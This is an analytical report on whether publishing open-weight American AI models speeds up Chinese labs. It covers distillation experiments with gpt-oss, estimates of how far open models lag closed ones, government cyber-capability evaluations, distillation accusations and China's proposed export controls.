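Joint writing raised the score on LiveCodeBench-Pro by 11.34 points and on OJBench by 6.68. Huang and colleagues, a Chinese research group, got this substantial improvement out of gpt-oss only after working out why the obvious method failed. They say this took a long time, and that they at first suspected that the problem was the quality of gpt-oss's answers.

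They also tried other teachers. Joint writing beat plain distillation by 16.79 points with gpt-oss, 3.45 with DeepSeek-R1 and only 1.07 with Qwen3-235B, which belongs to the same family as the student. Each figure is the gap between two ways of using the same teacher, so the figures don't show which teacher is best. But they suggest that a lab training a small Qwen model would lose much less by using plain distillation with Alibaba's larger model than with gpt-oss.

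Another result supports the sceptical view. The researchers also trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on 80,000 questions answered with gpt-oss. It improved, but still scored 10.99 points below Alibaba's finished Qwen3-8B on OJBench. This shows that the gpt-oss data could not replace Alibaba's own training, but it isn't a fair comparison of the teacher models because Alibaba had probably used far more data.

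Both groups improved small models of 4 billion to 30 billion parameters. That could help a company make cheaper products, but neither group tested whether gpt-oss's outputs would improve a model as large as Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V4. The outputs might help a model that size in areas where gpt-oss is unusually strong. If some Chinese labs also distil closed American models, as US companies allege, those labs need gpt-oss less.

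Unlike the attention sink, these methods required access to the model itself, not just a sentence in a model card. Yan and colleagues needed to know how likely gpt-oss was to write a given solution, and they needed to make it continue another model's unfinished text. Huang and colleagues had to switch between two models every few words, across tens of thousands of answers. The owner of a closed service could have refused to allow any of this.

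## What if the release can do something the rival's models cannot?

The parity argument applies only to releases that the rival's own open models match or exceed. At the end of 2026, no Chinese model matched the best closed American models on broad tests, and most estimates from that year put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind. If an American company had published the weights of its leading model, Chinese labs would have gained a model they could not yet build themselves.

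### How researchers measure the gap

Researchers usually take the best open model, look up when a closed model first reached the same score, and count the months in between. The research institute Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was about five months behind.

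Epoch AI found that the leading open models since January 2026 lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points. The seven-month average given earlier compares countries instead. It covers all Chinese models since 2023, open or closed, and Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 14 months. That average includes years when Chinese labs were further behind, so the gap in 2026 could be shorter.

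Any one model's score is uncertain. Epoch AI's range for K2.6 is 148 to 159, and the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the range spans about nine months of progress. The average lag across several models is more reliable than the lag of one.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, got a similar result from different data. It used METR's estimates of how long a task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, a model can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla put the gap at 4.4 months in September 2026. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the study as partly advocacy. Mozilla also calculated that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued,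 open models would catch up in about eleven months, but by November there were signs that the gap was widening.

### Tests by the British and American governments

The estimate of four to seven months that Commey cites comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or solving a cryptography problem. Each model had five attempts at each task. A technically minded novice could do the easiest tasks, while the eight hardest called for at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model that was four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

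AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cyber work.

AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has only a few such networks, and because a model can get stuck through poor planning as well as poor hacking. The networks also had no defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and AISI found that it had since narrowed. It warned that this narrowing did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps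 that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The US government's CAISI found a larger gap when it tested V4 Pro in April. Its method treats models like students taking an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of answering correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and rescaled the abilities so that 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so if V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 per cent chance. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

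The overall score hides large differences between tasks:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
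| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

A lab with V4 Pro would gain a lot from GPT-5.5 in rewriting software, but almost nothing in competition mathematics, because V4 Pro already solves nearly every problem there.

In July, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which it thought was probably the most capable open model when it was released. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as comparable to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber ability as comparable to that of Opus 4.6. The cyber finding agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, slightly lower than V4 Pro.

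The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how K3 and American models tried to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any program. K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the best American models achieved it for 20 on average. In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while two American models completed it six and seven times.

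These results are preliminary. The institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot's model was hosted, and they estimated K3's overall cyber ability from the Chrome test alone. They had also turned off some safeguards on the American models, so the public could not have got the same results. The comparison is fair for a hypothetical release, since people with a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

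### Why the estimates differ

The main estimates of the lag include two that Epoch AI published in the autumn of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with closed models. The other, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, tested how well models understood photographs of people's progress in assembling IKEA furniture.

| What the tests measured | Models tested | Lag behind closed American models |
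|---|---|---|
| General ability, on the ECI | Leading open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of task a model can complete | Leading open models, to September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| A long attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| General ability, on CAISI's tests | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
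| General ability, on CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Cyber ability, on a version of the ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | Leading open models | About 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind closed models, while CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and included some that were not public, which reduces the risk that the model had seen the questions in training. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two. It also pointed out that testers often use outside companies to run Chinese models, and a badly configured copy can score lower than the original, which makes the gap look larger. CAISI avoided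 this by running V4 Pro itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

A gap looks smallest just after the trailing side releases a strong model. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* noted that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

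Some comparisons give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 per cent. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, based on Chatbot Arena scores of 1,503 and 1,464. Under the Elo formula, that 39-point difference means voters should prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The 2.7 per cent figure means little because the scale has no natural zero. If the site added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall to 1.6 per cent without any model improving.

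### The gap behind and the gap ahead

A lag also doesn't show how long a rival would need to match the leading model, because it measures how long ago closed models were at the rival's present level. Marginal acceleration depends on how soon the rival would reach the released model's level without help.

The time by which a model trails the leader would equal the time its developer needs to reach the leader's current level if both sides improved steadily at the same rate, but the leading models tend to improve in jumps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. GLM-5.2 was therefore 3.4 months behind by the usual measure, but that doesn't measure how long its developer, Z.ai, would need to gain another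 nine points.

Epoch AI's figures show the same problem. The average gap it measured was 8 points, and the best models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, Chinese labs would need about seven months, not four, to gain 8 points. They might do it faster, since copying a known result is usually easier than achieving it first, or slower if they ran short of chips.

By late November 2026, the second possibility looked more likely. Tom's Hardware reported a forecast that the gap might grow to as much as nine months. American officials had tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting advanced processors elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed some releases because it had less access to these processors. Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Part of that 18-point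 difference comes from tests Artificial Analysis had recently added, on which Chinese models did worse.

### If an American company published its best model

Suppose Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 on 1 December 2026, and DeepSeek would otherwise have needed until June 2027 to build a model as good. T₀ − T₁ would be six months for the ability to run such a model. The effect on DeepSeek's own research could be smaller or larger, depending on what it did with the weights.

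DeepSeek could immediately use Fable as a research assistant to write and check the code for experiments, running as many copies as its processors allowed. Fable might, for example, help DeepSeek adapt its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, because the best closed models are much better than V4 Pro at rewriting programs in another language on PortBench. Adapting this software is harder than rewriting the small command-line tools in PortBench, so the benefit might be smaller than the scores suggest.

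DeepSeek could also use Fable to generate training data without the restrictions of a closed service. It could collect the full reasoning behind each answer and the probability Fable gave to every possible next word, which DeepSeek's own method of on-policy distillation needs. It could also continue training Fable on its own data instead of having to build a strong model first.

DeepSeek could inspect the weights to learn how large the model was, how its layers fitted together and how much of it was active for each token. This would probably help DeepSeek more than gpt-oss did, because OpenAI had kept its best methods out of that release, while Anthropic could not remove a design choice from a model that depended on it. But the weights would not reveal the training data or the failed experiments that had led to the design, so DeepSeek might understand the model and still be unable to build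 the next version.

Some of this would be expensive. In AISI's network attack, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. These are list prices, which include the developer's profit. A lab that had the weights would pay only for computing. Even so, DeepSeek would probably use the American model for difficult work and its own for routine jobs.

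### How the gain shrinks as the rival catches up

The released model would become less useful as DeepSeek's own models improved. Suppose that at first DeepSeek could do s times as much research with Fable as with its own best model, and that it would have needed g months to build an equivalent. If the advantage stayed the same throughout, DeepSeek would do s × g months' worth of work in g months and save (s − 1) × g months. If the advantage instead shrank steadily to zero over that period, it would save half as much:

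(s − 1) × g / 2.

Here are the savings for two gaps:

| Initial speed-up of research | Time saved with a 4-month gap | Time saved with an 8-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 months | 0.4 months |
| 50% | 1 month | 2 months |
| 100% | 2 months | 4 months |

Halving the gap halves the time the rival gains from the release, so the argument about parity becomes stronger as the rival approaches the frontier. But a four-month gap with models that double the pace of research gives the rival as much extra progress as an eight-month gap with models that raise it by half. If each new generation of models speeds up research more than the last, a short gap can reduce the leader's advantage as much as a long one used to. DeepSeek would also keep the time it had saved, even after it caught up.

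The speed-ups in the table are invented, and the real ones could be much smaller in Chinese labs because those labs are short of processors. The calculation covers only the research assistant. Training data and copied design choices would add to the saving.

Anthropic could avoid most of this by waiting. If it published Fable in June 2027, after DeepSeek had built an equally good model, DeepSeek would gain little from running it. Other Chinese labs could still gain a lot, though, if DeepSeek kept its new model closed.

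### What the distillation dispute suggests

Nobody has tested this directly, but American accusations of distillation offer indirect evidence of how much Chinese labs value better models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its closed Claude models without permission. In July, the US government made a similar accusation against Moonshot, which denied it. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models in what the agencies called a malicious and targeted effort (summarised in The Korea Times).

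If the accusations are true, the labs went to some trouble to get outputs from closed models when they could have used each other's open models for free, so they must have thought the closed models offered something more. With gpt-oss, by contrast, sceptics doubted that Alibaba would bother to train on a model no better than its own. The labs' alleged behaviour fits the parity argument, which is that a lab will seek help from models above its baseline and ignore those below it.

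There are good reasons for caution. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and the US government has an interest in explaining China's progress as copying. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot "entirely unfounded". A large number of requests to a closed model would not show that the customer trained on the answers, since developers also use rival models for ordinary coding and for comparison with their own. Nor would it show that the training worked, since researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that training on another model's answers can make a model worse.

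The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese labs. Heffernan reports its conclusion that the United States used about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which should have put it 13 months ahead, but that its actual lead was about 6.5 months. The institute attributed the difference to distillation. That seems too much to assign to one cause. Chinese labs may also have narrowed the gap through better algorithms, published American research or open models, and these effects are hard to separate in a calculation that starts from computing power alone. If distillation accounted for only half of the difference, it would be worth a little over three months.

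The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 was so weak at building cyberattacks. This could happen because closed services block many dangerous requests, so anyone collecting their answers gets few examples of successful attacks. K3 would then come close to American models in coding and office work but fall far behind in cyberattacks. The pattern would look the same if Moonshot had spent less effort on cybersecurity.

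A lab that can already distil a closed model by training on its answers gains less from the release of the model's weights, because it has part of what they offer. American companies made distillation harder in 2026. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and companies now hide more of their models' reasoning, which had reportedly become a problem for DeepSeek, according to Tom's Hardware. If these measures work, publishing a leading model's weights would help Chinese labs more than it would have a year earlier.

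### Users with one processor

A substitute can also fail because the user cannot run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3 because of the model's size. Its compressed weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, which would fill 20 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Tom's Hardware reports that the developers of vLLM, widely used software for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's much larger GB300 processors, and more for a busy service. At the rental price of $2 an hour assumed earlier for an H100, 64 processors would cost about $92,000 a month. The single processor that gpt-oss-120b needs would cost about $1,400.

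The difference matters most to Chinese users other than the large labs. The small Chinese models of August 2025 scored well below gpt-oss-120b, but whether these users really lacked a substitute depended on what they needed to do:

- A small company that wanted a chatbot or a coding tool could pay for Qwen3-235B through a hosted service and did not need its own hardware. It lacked a good substitute only if it had to keep its data private, or if it wanted to modify the model cheaply.
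- A university group was more likely to gain. Researchers who study or retrain a model need its weights, and many groups have only a few processors. They could rent more for a short experiment, but a project lasting months would soon become expensive.
- A military unit handling secret data would want to run a model on its own machines. The military researchers behind ChatBIT had used a much smaller model than gpt-oss-120b. A unit with a modern server could have run Qwen3-235B on two processors, so gpt-oss would have mattered most where there was room or power for only one.

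The advantage lasted roughly four to six months before a substitute was available. By December 2025, Qwen3-Next was almost level with gpt-oss-120b, and at four bits per parameter it would take up about 40 gigabytes and fit on one processor. In February 2026, Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted service that runs a model with 35 billion parameters. Epoch AI gives it 144.9 points on the ECI, compared with 140.8 for gpt-oss-120b. The margins of error overlap, so the lead isn't certain, but a user with one processor no longer had a clear reason to prefer the American model.

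In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card generally matched the best models of any size within a year. This lag is longer than the four months for open models in general, because someone has to produce a strong open model first and then fit the same ability into a much smaller one.

Mozilla's figures for September 2026 appear to show a wider gap, but Mozilla seems to have left out Qwen 3.8 27B, which fits on one H100 and had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index two weeks before Mozilla's data ended. Mozilla put the best open model that fits on one server about 10 points below the leading closed model on that index, and the best that fits on one processor 23 points below, with a score of 40. With Qwen included, a Chinese university with one processor was about as far behind as a university with a whole server.

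Hardware would also limit who benefited from the hypothetical release of Claude Fable. Anthropic has not published the model's size, but if it needed as many processors as Kimi K3, the immediate gains would go mainly to DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies with large computing clusters. Small firms and universities would have to wait for someone to distil it into a smaller model. By contrast, users with the least hardware had the most to gain from gpt-oss, and they were the least likely to build China's next leading model.

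## Do small gains add up, and does a release change what the rival does next?

Small gains can add up to a large one, even if no single release adds enough to matter. A release may change what Chinese labs do next, though events after August 2025 don't show that gpt-oss did. The parity argument also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish strong models, and in 2026 there were signs that some might stop.

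### Ten releases of two points each

The warning about small steps comes from the debate on misuse. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, to which 96 experts contributed, says that a company or regulator using marginal risk must first decide how much total risk it will tolerate. Otherwise it could accept one minor increase after another until it has accepted a dangerous technology, which the report calls a "boiling frog" scenario. The report adds that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

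The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, repeats the objection more briefly, as one reason marginal risk is hard to use in practice. Increases from successive releases can add up to a substantial total even if each looked acceptable. Neither passage quantifies the effect.

The same arithmetic applies to a rival's progress. Suppose two countries, A and B, take turns publishing models. The best open model scores 40 at the start, and each new one scores 2 points more than the last:

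| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Score | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 58 | 60 |

Every developer could truthfully claim to have added only 2 points to what was already available, yet the level has risen by 20.

Even if each of A's five models helped B only a little, the five together may have helped B a lot. The lenient form of the parity argument therefore fails as a defence of open release in general.

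The strict form still holds, because it requires that no release exceed the rival's best model or disclose a method the rival lacks. Each release that meets this condition adds nothing, so ten of them also add nothing. Country A violates the condition each time, since each of its models is 2 points better than anything B has. Real releases can violate it in smaller ways, as gpt-oss did when Xiaomi copied its attention sink.

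Gains from copied methods can accumulate too. If a lab adopted ten techniques that each cut training computation by 3 per cent, and the savings were independent, it would need about 26 per cent less computation (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Moonshot claims that changes to architecture, data and training made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2.

Kimi Delta Attention, one of K3's techniques, has mixed origins. Lambert explains in Interconnects that it resembles Gated Delta Networks, a design introduced in late 2024 that academics did much to develop. He had used a similar component in an American open model, and Alibaba's latest Qwen models had moved to a related design. Ideas like these spread through papers as well as weights, so ending Western open-weight releases would not stop them from accumulating.

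### Would the rival have reached 60 anyway?

A defender of open release can reply that B might have reached 60 without A's help. Whether this is true depends on how fast B's labs would have improved using only their own models. Suppose each country publishes one model every two months, so that the ten releases take ten months. These are the results for three speeds at which B might have improved alone:

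| B's progress alone, per two months | Time to reach 60 alone | Time saved by A's five releases | Average saving per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 10 months | None | None |
| 3 points | 13.3 months | 3.3 months | About 20 days |
| 2 points | 20 months | 10 months | 2 months |

In the middle case, each release saves B less than three weeks, but together the releases save close to four months, which is how far leading open models trailed closed ones in 2026.

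Three facts would help decide between these cases: whether B built its models with A's weights, outputs or methods; whether B's labs had better private models all along; and how fast B improved when A published little.

China's record looks more like the first case than the example does, because the two countries have not taken equal turns. By July 2026, the best American open model was far behind Kimi K3, so Chinese labs could not have reached K3's level mainly by running American open models. They must have relied mostly on their own work and each other's, and perhaps on the outputs of closed American models. The accumulated benefit of borrowed methods could still matter, but nobody has measured it.

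### When each side cites the other

In the example, A can defend each release by pointing to B's last model, and B can do the same with A's. The level can therefore rise indefinitely even though both countries are telling the truth.

When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it argued that Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 had already brought open models to a similar level in biology.

The closest Chinese equivalent is a general policy. In a framework that Z.ai helped write, Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for open models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. So whenever an American company improves its closed models, a Chinese developer could release a stronger open model than before with the same light checks.

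Z.ai was more cautious with its own GLM-5.3. Citing dual-use risks, it first gave the model to vetted security partners for testing, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues also repeat the warning about compounding risk, and advise developers to periodically review whether to change their threshold for release. There appears to be no documented case of a Chinese lab citing gpt-oss to defend a release, so there is little evidence that each side uses the other's releases to justify its own.

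A fixed limit would break the cycle. If A and B had agreed to publish nothing above 50, they would have stopped after the fifth release, although the sixth would have added no more than the others. Tse and colleagues use "red lines" of this kind for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. A fixed limit is harder to apply to competition, because help for a rival doesn't become unacceptable at any particular score. A government worried about acceleration would have to add up the time saved across many releases, perhaps over a year.

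### A spur or a drain

A lab may respond to a competitor's release even if it learns nothing from the weights. For example, a Chinese lab that lost its place in the rankings might bring forward its next release, train a larger model, or publish weights it had meant to keep private. If it would not have done so without the competitor's release, the effect on its progress is part of marginal acceleration.

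But a Western release could also slow Chinese labs by taking their users. Lambert thinks Chinese labs originally published their weights to gain adoption, attention and feedback, especially from developers in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) adds that open releases help Chinese start-ups attract investors and staff, and that foreign companies using Qwen might buy more of Alibaba's cloud services. A good Western open model competes for the same developers and customers.

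Share prices after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 suggest which companies would be most exposed. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, fell by 35.1 per cent between the close on 15 July 2026 and the close on 17 July, and MiniMax fell by 17.1 per cent (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Alibaba and Tencent fell by about 1 per cent each, while Xiaomi rose. Taboga thinks this is because large, diversified companies can earn money from a model in many ways, whereas Zhipu and MiniMax sell much the same thing as Moonshot.

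A Western open model as good as K3 might have hurt the same start-ups and made it harder for them to raise money. But Taboga warns against attributing the falls to K3 alone. Companies were reporting earnings that week, investors were revaluing semiconductor shares, and the conflict between the United States and Iran had escalated again.

Losing customers might not slow a lab's research. Within days of announcing K3, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Lambert notes that Chinese labs have generally had fewer users than American ones and so could devote more of their processors to training. If some of Moonshot's users had switched to a Western model, Moonshot might have had more processors to train its next model, at least until the lost revenue began to matter.

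Open models also put pressure on companies that sell closed ones. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". As Lambert explains it, cheap alternatives leave closed labs with less profit to reinvest and make them less attractive to investors. He expects this to slow the most advanced AI somewhat. The same pressure could affect ByteDance, whose leading products are closed. The pressure may be modest while the market grows quickly. Taboga found that use of closed American models on OpenRouter grew almost fortyfold in eighteen months, even as their share fell sharply.

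### What followed gpt-oss

As Mowshowitz had predicted, Chinese companies released many models in the months after gpt-oss, including MiniMax M2 in October and Kimi K2 Thinking in November. But they had already been releasing models quickly, with Qwen3 in April and Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 in July.

Mowshowitz also expected the gap with the United States to narrow. Epoch AI's estimates don't show this, though AISI's tests of cyber ability do.

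Other commentators discussed open models more generally. Gordon quotes Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, who wrote shortly before gpt-oss came out that the combined work of open developers "should easily soar past anything one company can do alone", but closed American models were still ahead at the end of 2026. Grace Shao, an analyst based in China, said that AI labs around the world were "feeling the heat" from open models. Her remark supports the idea of competitive pressure, but it isn't a prediction of how any Chinese lab would respond to gpt-oss.

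Even a burst of Chinese releases after gpt-oss would not show that gpt-oss caused it. Training a large model and preparing it for release takes months, so a model that appears soon after a competitor's was probably already under way. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 one day after Thinking Machines released Inkling, so work on K3 must have begun before Inkling came out. Moonshot may have timed the announcement for the World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai the next day.

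American releases raise the same problem. About a week after Moonshot announced K3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. According to Taboga, some commentators speculated that American labs keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but no public evidence confirms this.

A lab can decide to publish weights faster than it can build a model. On the weekend after K3's announcement, Alibaba said it would publish a version of Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters, although it had usually kept its largest models closed. If Alibaba was responding to a competitor, that competitor was most likely Moonshot, not a Western company.

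Statements from the people who made these decisions are better evidence than dates. Altman's admission that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history makes it more plausible that R1 influenced gpt-oss. A similar admission from a Chinese executive about gpt-oss, or internal plans that changed after its release, would support the claim that gpt-oss influenced Chinese labs.

### Signs that China may close its models

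In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Lambert took the speech as a commitment to keep Chinese AI open. Webster thinks Lambert reads too much into it, because Xi next called for security and control, and the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 plan that predates large language models. He thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

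Officials had already been discussing limits on overseas access. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes meetings the Ministry of Commerce led with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two people familiar with the talks said they covered limits on both closed and more open models. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones. Under their proposal, developers would have to keep the most sensitive models private or restrict them to domestic use.

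According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the planning ministry also tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and China's standards body began drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models.

On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists three technical thresholds for models: at least 2 trillion parameters, 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek-V4 was, would need about 500 billion active parameters to reach 10²⁶ operations, by the rule of thumb used earlier for training. That is roughly nine times as many as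 Amazon's Ergo has, so most open models would probably meet the size or ranking threshold before the computation threshold.

Accounts differ on which models the draft would cover. Shivam treats training on important Chinese data as a reason for control separate from model size. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* instead describes the size limit as applying to models trained on "important data", meaning information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. If that reading is right, a very large model trained only on other data might escape the limit.

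The draft would not ban open release. It would exempt technology already in the public domain and give exporters of open-source AI simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. It would also leave access through websites, apps and programming interfaces outside the controls.

But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies already have to register before exporting the listed technologies, and it found no precedent for requiring registration while such a list was still a draft. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Companies can therefore register and still release models openly, though registration gives officials a chance to learn about a release in advance.

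Alibaba kept its best model closed in spring 2026. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* attributes the decision to business strategy, on the grounds that DeepSeek and Moonshot were still publishing their best models. It calls this a first for Alibaba, but Lambert says the company had long kept its largest models closed.

By November, Alibaba had introduced its newest flagship Qwen without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot had meanwhile reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models. A weakened open model is partly closed, because other labs can download it but do not get everything its developer built.

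### Who would lose a substitute

A company that stopped publishing its weights could still use its own models. If Alibaba's private Qwen were better than a new Western release for everything Alibaba needed, it would have no more reason to run the Western model than before. It would, however, lose the feedback and adaptations that outside developers provide.

Other Chinese labs would lose access to future Qwen models but could keep using the published versions, so their position would worsen gradually. Even if Chinese companies had published nothing after November 2026, American open models would have had to gain about 16 points on the Artificial Analysis index to catch up with Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American release could still have helped a Chinese lab before then with a particular task, or if the lab could not afford to run K3.1 Pro.

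An export restriction might hurt these labs less than a company's own decision to stop releasing its weights, because the developer could still share them within China. But it could not post them on a public website, because foreigners could download them too. It would have to choose who received them, and might leave out a small start-up or a university.

Developers outside China would also be affected. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, is built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Qwen. These developers could still pay to use Chinese models online, but they could not run or modify new ones themselves. Many would want a Western open model instead, and a company that released one for them would also be making it available to Chinese developers.

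## How have governments and companies used the argument?

American export-control law has long included a rule similar to the parity argument, which lets the government lift a control on a product if the targeted country can get an equally good one elsewhere. In January 2025 the Biden administration applied similar reasoning to closed AI models. But the claim that Chinese labs would gain little from an American release does not appear in the main documents from the 2026 American dispute over open weights. Supporters of open models pointed instead to adoption, price, competition and security. Some wanted American models strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, and Chinese labs would have something to gain from such models.

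### When an export control stops working

If a Chinese factory can buy an equally good machine from a Chinese supplier, blocking the sale of an American one costs the American manufacturer a sale without depriving the factory of anything. The US legal term for this is foreign availability. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, assesses it so that companies aren't burdened with licensing when a control no longer has any effect.

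The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 768* sets out the export regulations' test for foreign availability. It covers only items the government controls for national security reasons. The Secretary of Commerce can find foreign availability only if an item meets four criteria. One of these, quantity, has a special definition for "controlled countries", which include China.

| Criterion | What it means for China | Applied to model weights |
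|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | China makes the item or can get it from a third country | Met, since anyone can download Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | Met by Chinese developers, though a Chinese fine-tune of Llama would be a doubtful case |
| Sufficient quantity | China has enough to meet its military needs, so American exports would not add significantly to its military potential | One copy is enough, but running it takes processors |
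| Comparable quality | The two items are alike in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and any other feature relevant to the control | Varies by task |

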